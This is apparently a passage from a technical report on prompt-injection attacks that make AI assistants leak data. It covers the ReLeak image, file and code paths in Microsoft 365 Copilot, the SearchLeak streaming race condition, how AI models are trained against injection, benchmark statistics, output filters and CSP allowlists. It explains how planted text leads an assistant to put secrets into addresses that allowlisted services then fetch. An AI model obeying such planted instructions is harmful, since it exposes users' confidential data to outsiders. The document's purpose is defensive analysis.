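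The **image path** closely resembled EchoLeak, except that Microsoft's Bing service, not Teams, passed the data to an outside server. Bing was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025. Whatever Microsoft had changed since then, an image request to one of its own services could still send data to an outside server. In the Russian-language report *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, Antipov (2026) notes that an earlier attack, SearchLeak, used a similar channel but needed at least one click.

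The **file path** used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents. Copilot saved a document containing a link whose address included confidential data. Microsoft's servers processed the file in the background and followed the link. Antipov reports that in Cato's tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the document.

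The **code path** was the most direct. Copilot can write and run Python programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Microsoft promised in its documentation that no network traffic would enter or leave it. The researchers got around the isolation, and a program running there sent data straight to an outside server.

| Path | What contacted the outside server | Would removing all images from answers have stopped it? | Repaired in 2026 |
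| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image (CVE-2026-124115) | Bing, after the browser loaded the image | Yes | 15 November |
| Saved file (CVE-2026-124132) | Microsoft's background file processing | No | 11 November |
| Code (CVE-2026-78501) | The program running in the sandbox | No | 17 September |

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so Microsoft took between four and just over seven weeks to repair the code path and roughly 12 to 16 weeks for each of the other two. Microsoft rated the code flaw Critical, which may explain the faster repair. That flaw's CVSS score is 8.6, revised from 7.4. Antipov could not confirm public scores for the others. As with EchoLeak, customers had nothing to install. Cato knew of no real attacks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), which summarises BleepingComputer's coverage.

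Cato's researchers found the flaws by directing AI agents that wrote test scenarios, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted their next attempts. This automation makes it easier to keep trying a probabilistic defence until something gets through. Microsoft could also use it to find flaws before attackers do.

### Defences placed at the renderer

Leaving links and images in Copilot's answers as plain text, as Google did in Vertex AI, would have stopped the image path but not the other two, which did not need the chat window to display an image. A stricter CSP would not have stopped those two either, because Microsoft's servers made the requests, not the employee's browser.

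An output filter that reads only the chat answer would also miss both attacks, because one hid the address inside a document and the other used a program to send the data. Microsoft could extend the filter to files and code, but it would have to recognise every kind of link in four document formats and every way a Python program can open a connection. The user couldn't have stopped the file attack either, because the data left after the conversation had ended.

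Renderer controls are still useful, because image loading was one of the ways data could leave Copilot, and an attacker needs only one. But when an assistant gains a new ability, such as saving files or running code, its developer has to check whether that ability can also send data out. Cato found that the code interpreter was also available in agents that customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, though Antipov reports no confirmation that the flaws extended to them.

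Microsoft's own systems made the final request in all three ReLeak attacks and, by Ravia's account, in EchoLeak. Microsoft could therefore apply a rule at the point where its servers contact the outside world, whatever the model had written. The rule for the code sandbox is simple, because Microsoft had already promised that the sandbox would have no network traffic. The flaw was in how Microsoft enforced that promise. A rule for Bing is harder to write, because a search engine has to contact outside servers. The rule would have to distinguish an ordinary image address from one containing an employee's data.

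A control applied earlier could block all three leak paths, because each depended on Copilot reading an outsider's email in the same context as confidential data. Provenance gating would keep the two apart, whether the data was going to leave through an image, a file or a program, although the EchoLeak case study's table marks it as unable to stop the leak. It would also make Copilot less useful, because an employee who wants help answering a customer's email from the company's internal price list needs the model to read both.

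## Training models to ignore planted instructions

Developers use training to try to make it safe for a model to read an outsider's email alongside internal documents. They train the model to treat any instructions in the email as part of the email's contents and to keep doing what the employee asked.

### How developers teach the ranking

Chat software uses special markers to show which parts of a model's input came from the developer, the user or a tool. The markers alone don't determine how much weight the model gives each part. In OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ranked these sources by priority, with the developer first, the user second, and text from tools and web pages last, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow that ranking.

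In some training examples, a lower-ranked passage gave an instruction that contradicted a higher-ranked one, and the correct answer was whatever the model would have written without the lower-ranked instruction. If the model was asked to summarize a web page containing a planted instruction, for example, the correct answer was an ordinary summary of the page. In other examples, the researchers split a single request into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to carry out all of them. Without these examples, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring everyone except the developer. The trained model resisted attacks better, including some types absent from its training data, but it also refused some harmless requests.

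The researchers took a shortcut with web pages and tool results, treating every instruction in them as one to ignore. This works for summaries, but not for a coding agent whose user wants it to follow the setup steps in a project's documentation, or for an assistant whose user tells it to do whatever a colleague's email asks. In those cases the model has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's request, and an attacker can write an instruction that appears to serve it.

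Later work relies more on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025) describes placing injections in simulated web pages and rewarding Claude for recognising and refusing them. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran automated attackers against Gemini and trained it on the injections those attackers found. The team warns that more capable models aren't automatically more secure.

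It is hard to grade how well a model ranks instructions. A model may fail a test because the task itself was too difficult, and a model that refuses everything will look well protected. OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (2026) deals with both problems by using tasks so simple that a short program can check the result, while an attacking model keeps producing new conflicts between instructions. After training on these tasks, GPT-5 Mini's average score across 16 tests of instruction ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

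### Test results from 2026

Developers usually publish their injection results in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes how they tested it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports two results from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

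How much training contributes to an attack success rate of zero depends on the software around the model. In May 2026, Opus 4.8 came close to zero in a browser test of the same size, but only with Anthropic's safeguards on. According to VentureBeat, 31.5% of attacks succeeded when extended thinking was on and the safeguards were off, leaving the model to rely on its training alone. With the safeguards on, 0.5% succeeded.

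Results also vary with the kind of work. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that an attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. For its later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic gives separate results for coding, computer use and browser use.

OpenAI publishes a robustness score, where higher is better. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the October 2026 figures and takes the indirect ones from an analysis of OpenAI's system card by the research blog CellCog. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% when a user's message conflicted with its standing instructions, but 97.13% when the hostile instruction came from outside content. The smaller GPT-6 Luna scored 95.80% on the second test. These scores can't be compared with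 Anthropic's. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for the earlier GPT-5.5 covered only attacks OpenAI already knew about, on one kind of connection to outside data.

The available evidence on Google's newest models comes from PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark on which any attack succeeds against Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, the model withstands the other published tests but isn't immune.

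People can find attacks that a fixed benchmark lacks. Gray Swan ran a three-week competition in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though all 13 models are now old. An attack counted only if the model took a harmful action and hid it from the user, so attacks that made a model misbehave openly were scored as failures.

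### The Trajectory Labs test

The most favourable result is still from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs and described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, and Anthropic had not seen the scenarios. An attempt succeeded if the agent took an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or phishing for a password. Anthropic writes that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, where software approves the agent's steps in place of the user.

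That sentence means 720 attempts for each Claude model in auto mode, or 2,160 in total. Running 72 scenarios ten times makes 720 attempts for a single model, and the percentages rule out 720 attempts shared among the three. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex without an approval check, failed in 19.03% of attempts. That is 137 out of 720, and no whole number out of 240 gives the same percentage. The Claude models without auto mode failed in 0.09% of attempts on average, which is less than one in 720 but matches two in 2,160.

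An attack that never succeeds in testing may still have a success rate above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the success rate *p* at which *n* independent attempts would all fail one time in twenty. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly 3/*n*, or about 0.4% for 720 attempts.

But ten runs of one scenario provide less evidence than single runs of ten different scenarios, because a model that resists a particular email once will probably resist it again. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + 9ρ, where 9 is the number of repeats after the first run and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If ρ is 0.5, the 720 attempts count as about 131 independent ones, and the bound rises to 2.3%. If runs of a scenario always come out the same way, only the 72 scenarios count, and the bound is 4.1%. Pooling the three models would lower the bound less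 than the larger total suggests, because the models are closely related and faced the same scenarios. The test therefore supports an upper bound of between 0.4% and 4% for each model, for attacks like those in the set.

Auto mode adds two defences to the trained model. Probes scan the text that tools return for likely injections, and a classifier checks whether each proposed action fits what the user wanted. In this test, there were two failures in 2,160 without auto mode and none with it. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so the low failure rate is mostly due to the models themselves. The approval check in Codex had a larger effect, cutting GPT-5.6 Sol's failures from 19.03% to 5.83%. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of that check.

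The classifier on its own is weaker than the headline result suggests. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested it by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

The test is limited evidence of how the models would hold up against a determined attacker. Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models in the results. It also used its own browser connection, without the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions, so the test did not measure either company's full product.

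### What a small failure rate means over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate per attempt, that chance is about 63% after 100 attempts. With a 0.4% rate, it is 33%. With a 0.1% rate, it is just under 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000.

Measured results grow more slowly than this formula predicts. The table compares the prediction with figures for Claude Opus 4.5, with the safeguards used in its test, and Claude Opus 4.6, without added safeguards. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat's account of the graphical interface test.

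| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

This is probably because the average hides differences between scenarios. Attacks succeed within a few attempts in some scenarios and almost never in others, so later attempts are mostly made against the resistant ones. Whenever *p* varies like this, applying the formula to the average rate overstates the chance of at least one success. Even so, a 63% chance of success after 100 attempts is a serious risk for a company whose employees receive thousands of emails from strangers.

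Attempts can also be related in ways that help the attacker. Someone who sees an attack fail can change it to give the next attempt a better chance. If an attacker sends one message to a million people, the results depend heavily on that message, which may fail almost everywhere or work on a large share of them. Correlation changes the chance of at least one leak, but not the average number of leaks. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a million hostile messages would cause 1,000 leaks on average, however unevenly they were distributed.

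### Attacks designed for the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Attackers who could adapt to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The defences included specially trained models, classifiers and prompting methods such as Microsoft's Spotlighting.

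The specially trained models in that study were research systems, so the 90% figure cannot be applied to Opus 5. But the study gives a reason to discount near-zero scores from attacks that were not adapted to the model being tested, including the Trajectory Labs score. Nicholas Carlini, the study's second author, also contributed to Anthropic's article on auto mode.

An adapted attack on auto mode appeared within weeks. On 27 August 2026, Willison (2026) linked to work by Johann Rehberger, who reported an attack that succeeded 80% of the time. This is compatible with Trajectory Labs' zero successes in 720 attempts, because Trajectory Labs estimated how often a set of attacks tuned on an older model would work, while Rehberger looked for one attack that would.

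### Written warnings compared with network rules

Many companies build on a model they can't retrain, but they can write security rules into the prompt or restrict what the agent may contact. Lan and colleagues at eBay compared the two approaches in their February 2026 experiment on silent leaks.

The researchers' agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and automatically loaded a preview of any web page the user mentioned. The user always asked for a summary. The researchers placed a secret directly in the model's context and gave it a system prompt that explained only how to use tools. They tried 16 versions of the attack, 30 times each. In 423 of the 480 runs (88%), the agent sent a request to the attacker's server, and in 95% of those cases the answer shown to the user looked harmless. In 120 runs with ordinary pages, it never contacted that server. Simple planted instructions worked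 in 99% of runs, compared with 77% for more complicated ones.

The researchers then tested defences against one of the simple versions, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Where it acts | Runs that leaked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 100% |
| Security rules in the system prompt | Prompt | 66.7% |
| Tags marking outside text as untrusted | Prompt | 100% |
| Rules and tags together | Prompt | 56.7% |
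| Domain allowlist | Network | 0% |
| Block on suspicious-looking addresses | Network | 0% |
| Keyword filter on outgoing addresses | Outgoing content | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | Outgoing content | 0% |
| All of the above | All three | 0% |

Two thirds of attacks still worked when the prompt told the model never to obey web content. The tags, which resemble the delimiting version of Spotlighting, made no difference by themselves. The gap between 66.7% and 56.7% could easily be chance, since each figure comes from only 30 runs.

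The allowlist's perfect score was almost guaranteed, since the researchers chose an attacker's domain that was clearly not on the list. The experiment confirmed that the rule worked whatever the model wrote, but it didn't test the weakness behind EchoLeak, where a permitted server passed the data on. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can route data through legitimate sites.

The results for the two content filters are harder to interpret. The keyword filter was triggered in only 23.3% of runs, which the paper suggests is because the model sometimes rewrote the secret in another form. But a rewritten secret should have passed the filter, and no run leaked the secret. With the other filter, the model never attempted to output the secret. The paper attributes this to the model avoiding random-looking strings while that filter was active, but doesn't explain how the model would have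 known about the filter.

None of this measures training for injection resistance. A written warning relies on a ranking the model may never have learned, and the test used one small model in conditions that favoured the attacker. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably. The Claude results are evidence against that as a general rule. But GPT-5.6 Sol's 19% failure rate in the same test suggests that capability alone doesn't protect a model, which fits Google DeepMind's warning.

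### How rare is rare enough?

Some people at Anthropic think the problem is nearly solved for their own products. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said in July 2026 that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Her colleague Thariq Shihipar later joked that the auto mode article should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". Wu was comparing against human reviewers, who approve most dangerous commands in tests. A model that fails once in a thousand attempts is a large improvement on that, and it can still do work that stricter controls would prevent.

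Simon Willison accepts the comparison with human reviewers but not the conclusion. His view that 99% is a failing grade comes from application security. A developer can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and user text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command, however it is worded. Language models have no equivalent way to keep commands separate from other text.

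Willison (2026), writing the day after Anthropic's announcement, also doubted that any version of auto mode could catch a harmful step disguised as routine project setup. He had predicted a disaster involving coding agents in 2026 and said he would "dearly like to be proved wrong". He responded to the new results by working harder on running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

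The two sides disagree partly about who the attacker is. Trajectory Labs' figures are a fair guide to the risk from attacks written for another model and scattered across the web, but a poor guide to the risk from someone willing to study one product for a month. Training may already make leaks from the first kind of attack rare. Rehberger's result and the record of the twelve published defences support Willison on the second kind of attacker.

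They also disagree about how much usefulness the alternative would sacrifice. Users of a chat window lose little when outside images are blocked, so even a failure rate as low as 0.1% doesn't justify allowing them. A coding agent loses much more without network access, because it has to read documentation, install packages and publish code. The choice there is often between a well-trained model and a much less useful product, so even a modest reduction in the failure rate is valuable.

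### Harm that sends nothing out

A planted instruction in a product review can make an assistant recommend the wrong product. No data leaves the system, so allowlists, image rules and address checks have nothing to block. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) lists several harms of this kind. An agent that follows planted instructions may take a dangerous action with a tool, mislead the user or, if someone has corrupted its long-term memory, keep making bad decisions.

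Permissions can prevent some of these attacks, since an assistant that can't delete calendar entries won't delete them for an attacker. But if the user wants the assistant to manage the calendar, a harmful deletion and a helpful one are the same tool call, and only the surrounding conversation distinguishes them. The model has that conversation in its context, which gives it information that a rule checking the tool's name lacks.

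Injections can also spread through an assistant's normal work. Cross describes tests in which OpenAI's red team, the staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses, found planted text that agents copied into email replies, files and Slack messages, where other agents could read it. A company would have to remove features its customers use to ban those outputs. A filter could look for copied instructions, but like Microsoft's injection classifier, it would have difficulty telling them from ordinary workplace requests.

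Other layers have even less to check when the harm is a false summary. A second model could compare the summary with the source, but it would have to read the same planted text and would need the same training to resist it. Most published results also leave out this kind of harm. Trajectory Labs counted irreversible actions, and Gray Swan's competition counted harmful actions that the agent concealed, so an assistant that only slanted its summary would probably have passed both tests.

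## Output filtering: SearchLeak and Gemini's link redaction

An output filter processes an answer after the model has written it, so it can remove a dangerous URL regardless of why the model wrote it. Some filters delete markup or escape it, rewriting its special characters so that the browser displays them as text instead of acting on them. Others redact suspicious links, or find and mask private data such as passwords.

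The right safeguard for a model's output depends on where the output goes next. Singh and colleagues point out that software often passes it straight to a web page, a command line, a database or another service. They recommend different safeguards for each destination, because escaping text for a web page doesn't make it safe as a database command.

For answers on a screen, how reliably a filter can block image requests depends on its position relative to the renderer. A filter that runs before the renderer can prevent a request only if it correctly identifies the text that the renderer will turn into an image. Copilot's filter failed to do this in EchoLeak. A filter inside the renderer avoids this problem because it works on the elements themselves before the browser loads them. A filter that runs after the browser has displayed the answer can change what the user sees but can't undo a request.

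### SearchLeak: a filter that ran too late

*SearchLeak*, published by the data security company Varonis on 15 June 2026, describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise that depended on this timing. It targeted Copilot's search page, where employees look through their company's emails, meetings and files.

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a long answer can take many seconds. Most assistants therefore stream the answer, displaying each part as the model produces it. *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025), a paper on privacy leaks in language models, notes that streaming shows users parts of an answer before anyone has been able to check or correct them. In SearchLeak, the browser also acted on those parts:

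1. The victim clicked a link to Copilot's real search page. The link contained text for the search box, and Copilot treated that text as instructions.
2. Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and began an answer containing an image, with the title of an email in the image's address.
3. The browser displayed the unfinished answer and requested the image.
4. Copilot finished the answer. Only then did Microsoft's filter wrap it in a code block, which makes a browser show markup as plain text.

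The email title had already leaked by the last step. This is a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on which of two events happens first.

A filter that waits for the finished answer has to keep the text from the browser until then, which this filter failed to do. Its method was otherwise sound. Wrapping the whole answer in a code block avoids having to recognise each way of writing a link or image, and a finished answer is easier to judge than a fragment.

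The browser's CSP should have been a second obstacle, since it blocked images from unknown servers, but it allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. When a user gives Bing's image search the address of a picture, Bing's own servers fetch that picture to find similar ones. The browser contacted Bing, as the CSP allowed, and Bing then requested an address on the attacker's server that contained the email's title. The CSP didn't apply to Bing's request, just as it hadn't applied when a Microsoft Teams service passed data on in EchoLeak.

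According to Varonis, the attack needed all of these weaknesses. The image would have stayed as text if the filter had run in time, and the CSP would have blocked the request if Bing hadn't fetched outside images. The attack could reach anything the employee could open, including still-valid security codes. Software that checks links for phishing was unlikely to block the link because it led to a real Microsoft site.

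### The repair and its severity ratings

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. By the time it published its record of the flaw, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June, Microsoft had completed the fix and knew of no real attacks.

The record for CVE-2026-42824 classifies the flaw as a command injection and doesn't mention streaming or Bing, so outsiders can't tell which of the weaknesses Microsoft removed. ReLeak's image path, which researchers reported that summer, also ran through Bing, so Microsoft may not have fully closed that route.

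Microsoft rated the flaw Critical, the top of its own scale, but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5 out of 10, which counts as medium. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw* (2026) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, or high, while The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* says the database also gave it 6.5.

A change history on the tracking site cvefeed.io, also titled *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), explains the difference. Microsoft scored the flaw as requiring some action by the victim. The only change in a second score, added on 8 June, is that the victim doesn't have to do anything. SearchLeak needed a click, so Microsoft's 6.5 fits Varonis's account better. Both scores are also based on data theft alone, with no damage to the data or interruption of service, which is partly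 why a flaw that exposed a whole mailbox could be rated medium.

### Does filtering at render time solve it?

Varonis advises companies to treat streamed output as untrusted and to sanitize it "at render time, not as a post-processing step". Following this advice would have fixed the order of events in SearchLeak, but whether it would have stopped the leak depends on what the sanitizer removes.

Many sanitizers mainly block scripts, which are programs that run inside the page. In an April article on Google's Chrome developer site, Nalpas (2026) advised developers to sanitize a model's combined output before displaying it. Her sample code permits only a short list of elements, but the list includes images and links, and the code doesn't restrict their addresses. A page built this way would block a malicious script but still load the image in SearchLeak, unless a CSP stopped it. The documentation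 for TanStack, a set of tools for building web pages, is clearer about which protections are left to the developer. TanStack's renderer escapes raw HTML, the code that web pages are written in, and removes links that would run a program, but developers set the rules for outside images and links.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worked through the same choice in public while building its AI Window assistant. According to Mozilla's *Add rendering-layer URL validation for AI Window chat messages*, engineers first planned to search the model's raw text for web addresses and turn untrusted ones into plain text before the answer reached the window. They dropped this plan in January 2026 because the security code and the renderer would each have worked out the text's structure separately and could have identified different links. The early version also let answers through if the check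 itself failed.

Firefox now checks the links that the renderer produces. Every link starts disabled and works only if its address is on a list of trusted addresses for that conversation, such as ones the user has mentioned. At first, links were slow to become clickable because the window had to query another part of the browser about each message. The engineers fixed this by sending the list to the window in advance, so the renderer could check each link immediately. Mozilla completed the work for Firefox 150.

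A check on a link can finish a second late without harm if the link stays disabled until then, but a check on an image has to finish before the image reaches the page.

Sanitizing just before display can also bring back the problem of two parsers. DOMPurify, a widely used sanitizer, can parse text and return a cleaned version as text, which the browser then parses again. web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* warns that differences between the two parses can create vulnerabilities. Browser makers designed the Sanitizer API, which is built into the browser, to avoid the second parse.

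Varonis's advice is therefore right about timing but incomplete, because a developer also has to decide which elements may make requests. The safest place to apply that decision is in the code that creates the elements.

### Three ways to filter a streamed answer

The simplest design buffers the whole answer, holding the text back until the model has finished and the filter has checked it. Microsoft's code block would have stopped SearchLeak if Copilot had done this. But buffering makes the user wait for the last token before seeing the first, as explained by WSO2, a company whose software passes requests between applications and language models. At 50 tokens a second, a 1,000-token answer would take 20 seconds to appear. Buffering also doesn't help if the filter misreads the text, since it would make the same mistake on the finished answer.

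A company can instead **filter the answer piece by piece**. Chrome for Developers' *Best practices to render streamed LLM responses* (2025) warns against checking each piece separately, because dangerous markup can be split between two pieces that both look harmless. It recommends running all the text received so far through a sanitizer each time a new piece arrives, and stopping the display if the sanitizer removes anything. The user may then lose the rest of a useful answer because of one bad element.

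The delay can be short if the software holds back only what it can't yet interpret. An asterisk, for example, might begin a list item or a word in bold, so some parsers wait for the next characters before displaying it. Shopify's parser reads an answer one character at a time and holds back only what looks like Markdown, until the element is complete. A filter could use that pause to check an image's full address before the browser receives any of it.

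Some services let customers avoid even this delay, but this seriously weakens protection. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* says that the filter in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, by default scans one or more pieces of a response before the user receives them. In asynchronous mode, Bedrock sends each piece immediately, scans it in the background and blocks later pieces if it finds a problem. Microsoft offers customers of its model service a similar choice.

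The asynchronous mode may be acceptable for rude language, where a user briefly sees a bad sentence before the answer stops. It doesn't work for an image address, because the data leaves with the first request, before the answer stops, as happened in SearchLeak. AWS also doesn't support masking sensitive information in this mode, which makes sense because the user already has the text.

The third design **renders only a small permitted set of elements**, such as headings, lists and bold text, and leaves everything else as plain text. It adds almost no delay because the renderer can handle each element as it arrives, but some formatting is lost. The set has to exclude outside images to prevent automatic fetches. The *EchoLeak* case study recommends a set that doesn't exclude them.

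| Design | What the user waits for | What the user loses | Would it have stopped SearchLeak? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buffer the whole answer | The end of the answer | Only what the filter removes | Yes |
| Filter piece by piece | The current piece or element | Possibly the rest of the answer | Yes, if it removes the image before display |
| Small permitted set | Almost nothing | All other formatting | Yes, if the set excludes outside images |

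For an assistant that mostly answers in text, the permitted set is the best of these options because it is the only one that neither delays the answer nor relies on a filter to find dangerous text. Buffering suits short answers, or products where nobody watches the text appear. A product that has to show external images needs piecewise filtering and a rule about which addresses are acceptable.

### Why scanning for secrets is unreliable

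A filter could ignore markup and look for the private data itself. This works best for data with a fixed format, such as payment card numbers, but much private information has none. In Varonis's demonstration, the stolen text was an email title containing a security code, and a short run of digits like that could equally be an order number.

A scanner can also miss a secret that has a recognisable format, because a language model can rewrite the secret in a different form that the attacker can later convert back. The scanner's pattern was written for the original form, so it doesn't match the new one. Developers can add patterns for the forms they know about, but the attacker needs only one they left out.

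A filter can also miss a secret that is split into parts. It can find a secret that runs across two pieces of a streamed answer by joining the pieces, but if the parts leave in separate requests or answers, no single text contains the whole secret. Embrace The Red says, in discussing OpenAI's address check, that leaking small amounts of information still seems straightforward. A filter could record everything an assistant sends, but it would have to recognise that several harmless-looking fragments belong together.

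A scanner strict enough to block every long string of letters and digits that means nothing to a reader would also break many legitimate links, because ordinary web addresses often contain such strings.

A company could use a second model to check whether an answer leaks anything. *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google* (2026), a summary of a conference talk by Google's Nicolas Lidzborski, explains that this approach is weak because the text under review can contain instructions for the model reviewing it. Lidzborski considers filtering that reacts to known attacks a losing strategy. He prefers structural limits, such as blocking requests to outside servers once an assistant has read a user's private files.

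Secret scanning is still worth having for accidents, because nobody is trying to disguise the secret. For example, an assistant might quote a password from a document to someone who shouldn't see it.

### Gemini: one rule for images, another for links

Google's output filtering checks web addresses instead of looking for secrets. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (13 June 2025), published two days after Aim Security published EchoLeak, describes how the company protects its assistant Gemini. Along with model training, it lists classifiers for incoming text, reminders to the model to stay on task, confirmation before risky actions, notices to users about blocked attacks, and two filters on the answer.

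One filter blocks images with outside addresses from rendering. Google says this makes EchoLeak's image leak "not applicable to Gemini". The other checks links using Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous websites. If a user asks for a summary of an email thread that contains a dangerous link, Gemini's answer shows "suspicious link removed" in place of the link.

The image rule applies to every outside image, so Google doesn't have to know anything about the server, but the link rule blocks only addresses that Safe Browsing flags as unsafe, and a site that nobody has reported may pass. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, classes this handling of addresses as a deterministic defence. Google controls it centrally and can block a newly discovered attack by changing a setting, which is faster than retraining a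 model. This speed helps only after someone has reported the attack, so it doesn't protect the first victim.

The security company Tenable tested Gemini from outside and confirmed much of this. Its researchers found that Google filtered or restricted images and links, cut off suspicious answers and sent links through a Google address. They therefore looked for a way to get data out through Gemini's tools, and reported a vulnerability in its browsing tool. The filters on the displayed answer did not cover the tool's requests.

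### What Checkmarx found, and how the vendors replied

Checkmarx, which sells software for finding security flaws, tested Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Its *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* confirms that Gemini blocked leaks through images but reports that it could still put private data into a clickable link. In Copilot Chat, the researchers found that an image could send out an access key from a programmer's working environment without a click.

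The picture never appeared on screen in the Copilot demonstration, but the request for it still reached the researchers' server. So a missing picture doesn't prove that a filter has worked. An engineer has to look at the network traffic to check whether the request was blocked.

Checkmarx reported the behaviour to Microsoft on 15 October 2025. Microsoft closed the report on 4 November without a fix, saying that the behaviour was not a security vulnerability. It said that the attack needed multiple actions that users don't take by default and didn't work reliably in different environments, and that the product displayed warnings. Microsoft also assumes that programmers review and trust the code they choose to run. It did pass the report to its engineers so that they could consider making the behaviour clearer to users.

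Some of this is reasonable, since a leak that requires a user to change settings and dismiss warnings is less serious than EchoLeak, which required neither. The argument about trusted code is weaker. Checkmarx says the hostile text could come from an ordinary online article, and a programmer who trusts a project's code hasn't agreed to trust every page the assistant reads.

Google received its report on 5 October 2025 and closed it four days later as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". Google said the problem was not severe enough to track as a security bug. Checkmarx called this an acceptable answer, but argued that Google should warn users, since they now have to manage the risk themselves.

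Not rendering links at all would be a complete fix, and Google did this in Vertex AI in 2023, but it would inconvenience users more than the fix for images. Gemini's users would miss links more than Vertex AI's users, because they often want to open the sources behind an answer. Firefox's approach is less drastic, since links from a known list still work.

*Securing Workspace GenAI at Google* describes a similar rule, "link grounding", which Lidzborski recommended in his March 2026 talk. It removes any address that the model wrote without a source in its input. The rule would remove an address that the model had filled with a user's private data, even if Safe Browsing had never encountered the site and the data was unrecognisable. It would also remove correct addresses that the model remembered from training, so a user who asked for a museum's website might get the museum's name without a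 link.

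## Domain allowlists: Bard, Agentforce and Superhuman

Link grounding removes an address if the model had no source for it. A domain allowlist checks only where the request is going, so it needs no information about the conversation. Browsers enforce such lists through content security policies, which blocked the simplest image leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot and Google Bard. But researchers have repeatedly gotten data out of AI products through allowlisted servers.

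### What the browser checks

A CSP consists of directives, most of which name a kind of resource and list the places the page may load it from. A short policy for a chat page might read:

`Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'self'; img-src 'self' https://images.example`

The first directive lets the page load any kind of resource from its own server, written as `'self'`. The second sets a separate list for images. Under the W3C standard, a specific directive replaces the default instead of adding to it, so the developer has to repeat `'self'` in the image list for the page to load images from its own server.

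The image list blocks OpenAI's placeholder address even if an output filter missed the image or ran too late.

A developer can narrow an allowlist entry to one folder or file, or widen it with a wildcard. The entry `*.images.example` would include servers set up under that domain years later.

The default matters too. W3C's standard gives an example of a policy that bans all images, scripts and fonts but sets no default, so data could still leave through other requests. One such request is a prefetch, in which the browser loads something in advance in case the user needs it. The standard suggests starting with a default that permits nothing, then adding only what the page needs.

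### What the check leaves out

The example policy, like Bing Chat's, can't stop private data from going to a listed server, so it prevents theft only if outsiders can't access what those servers receive.

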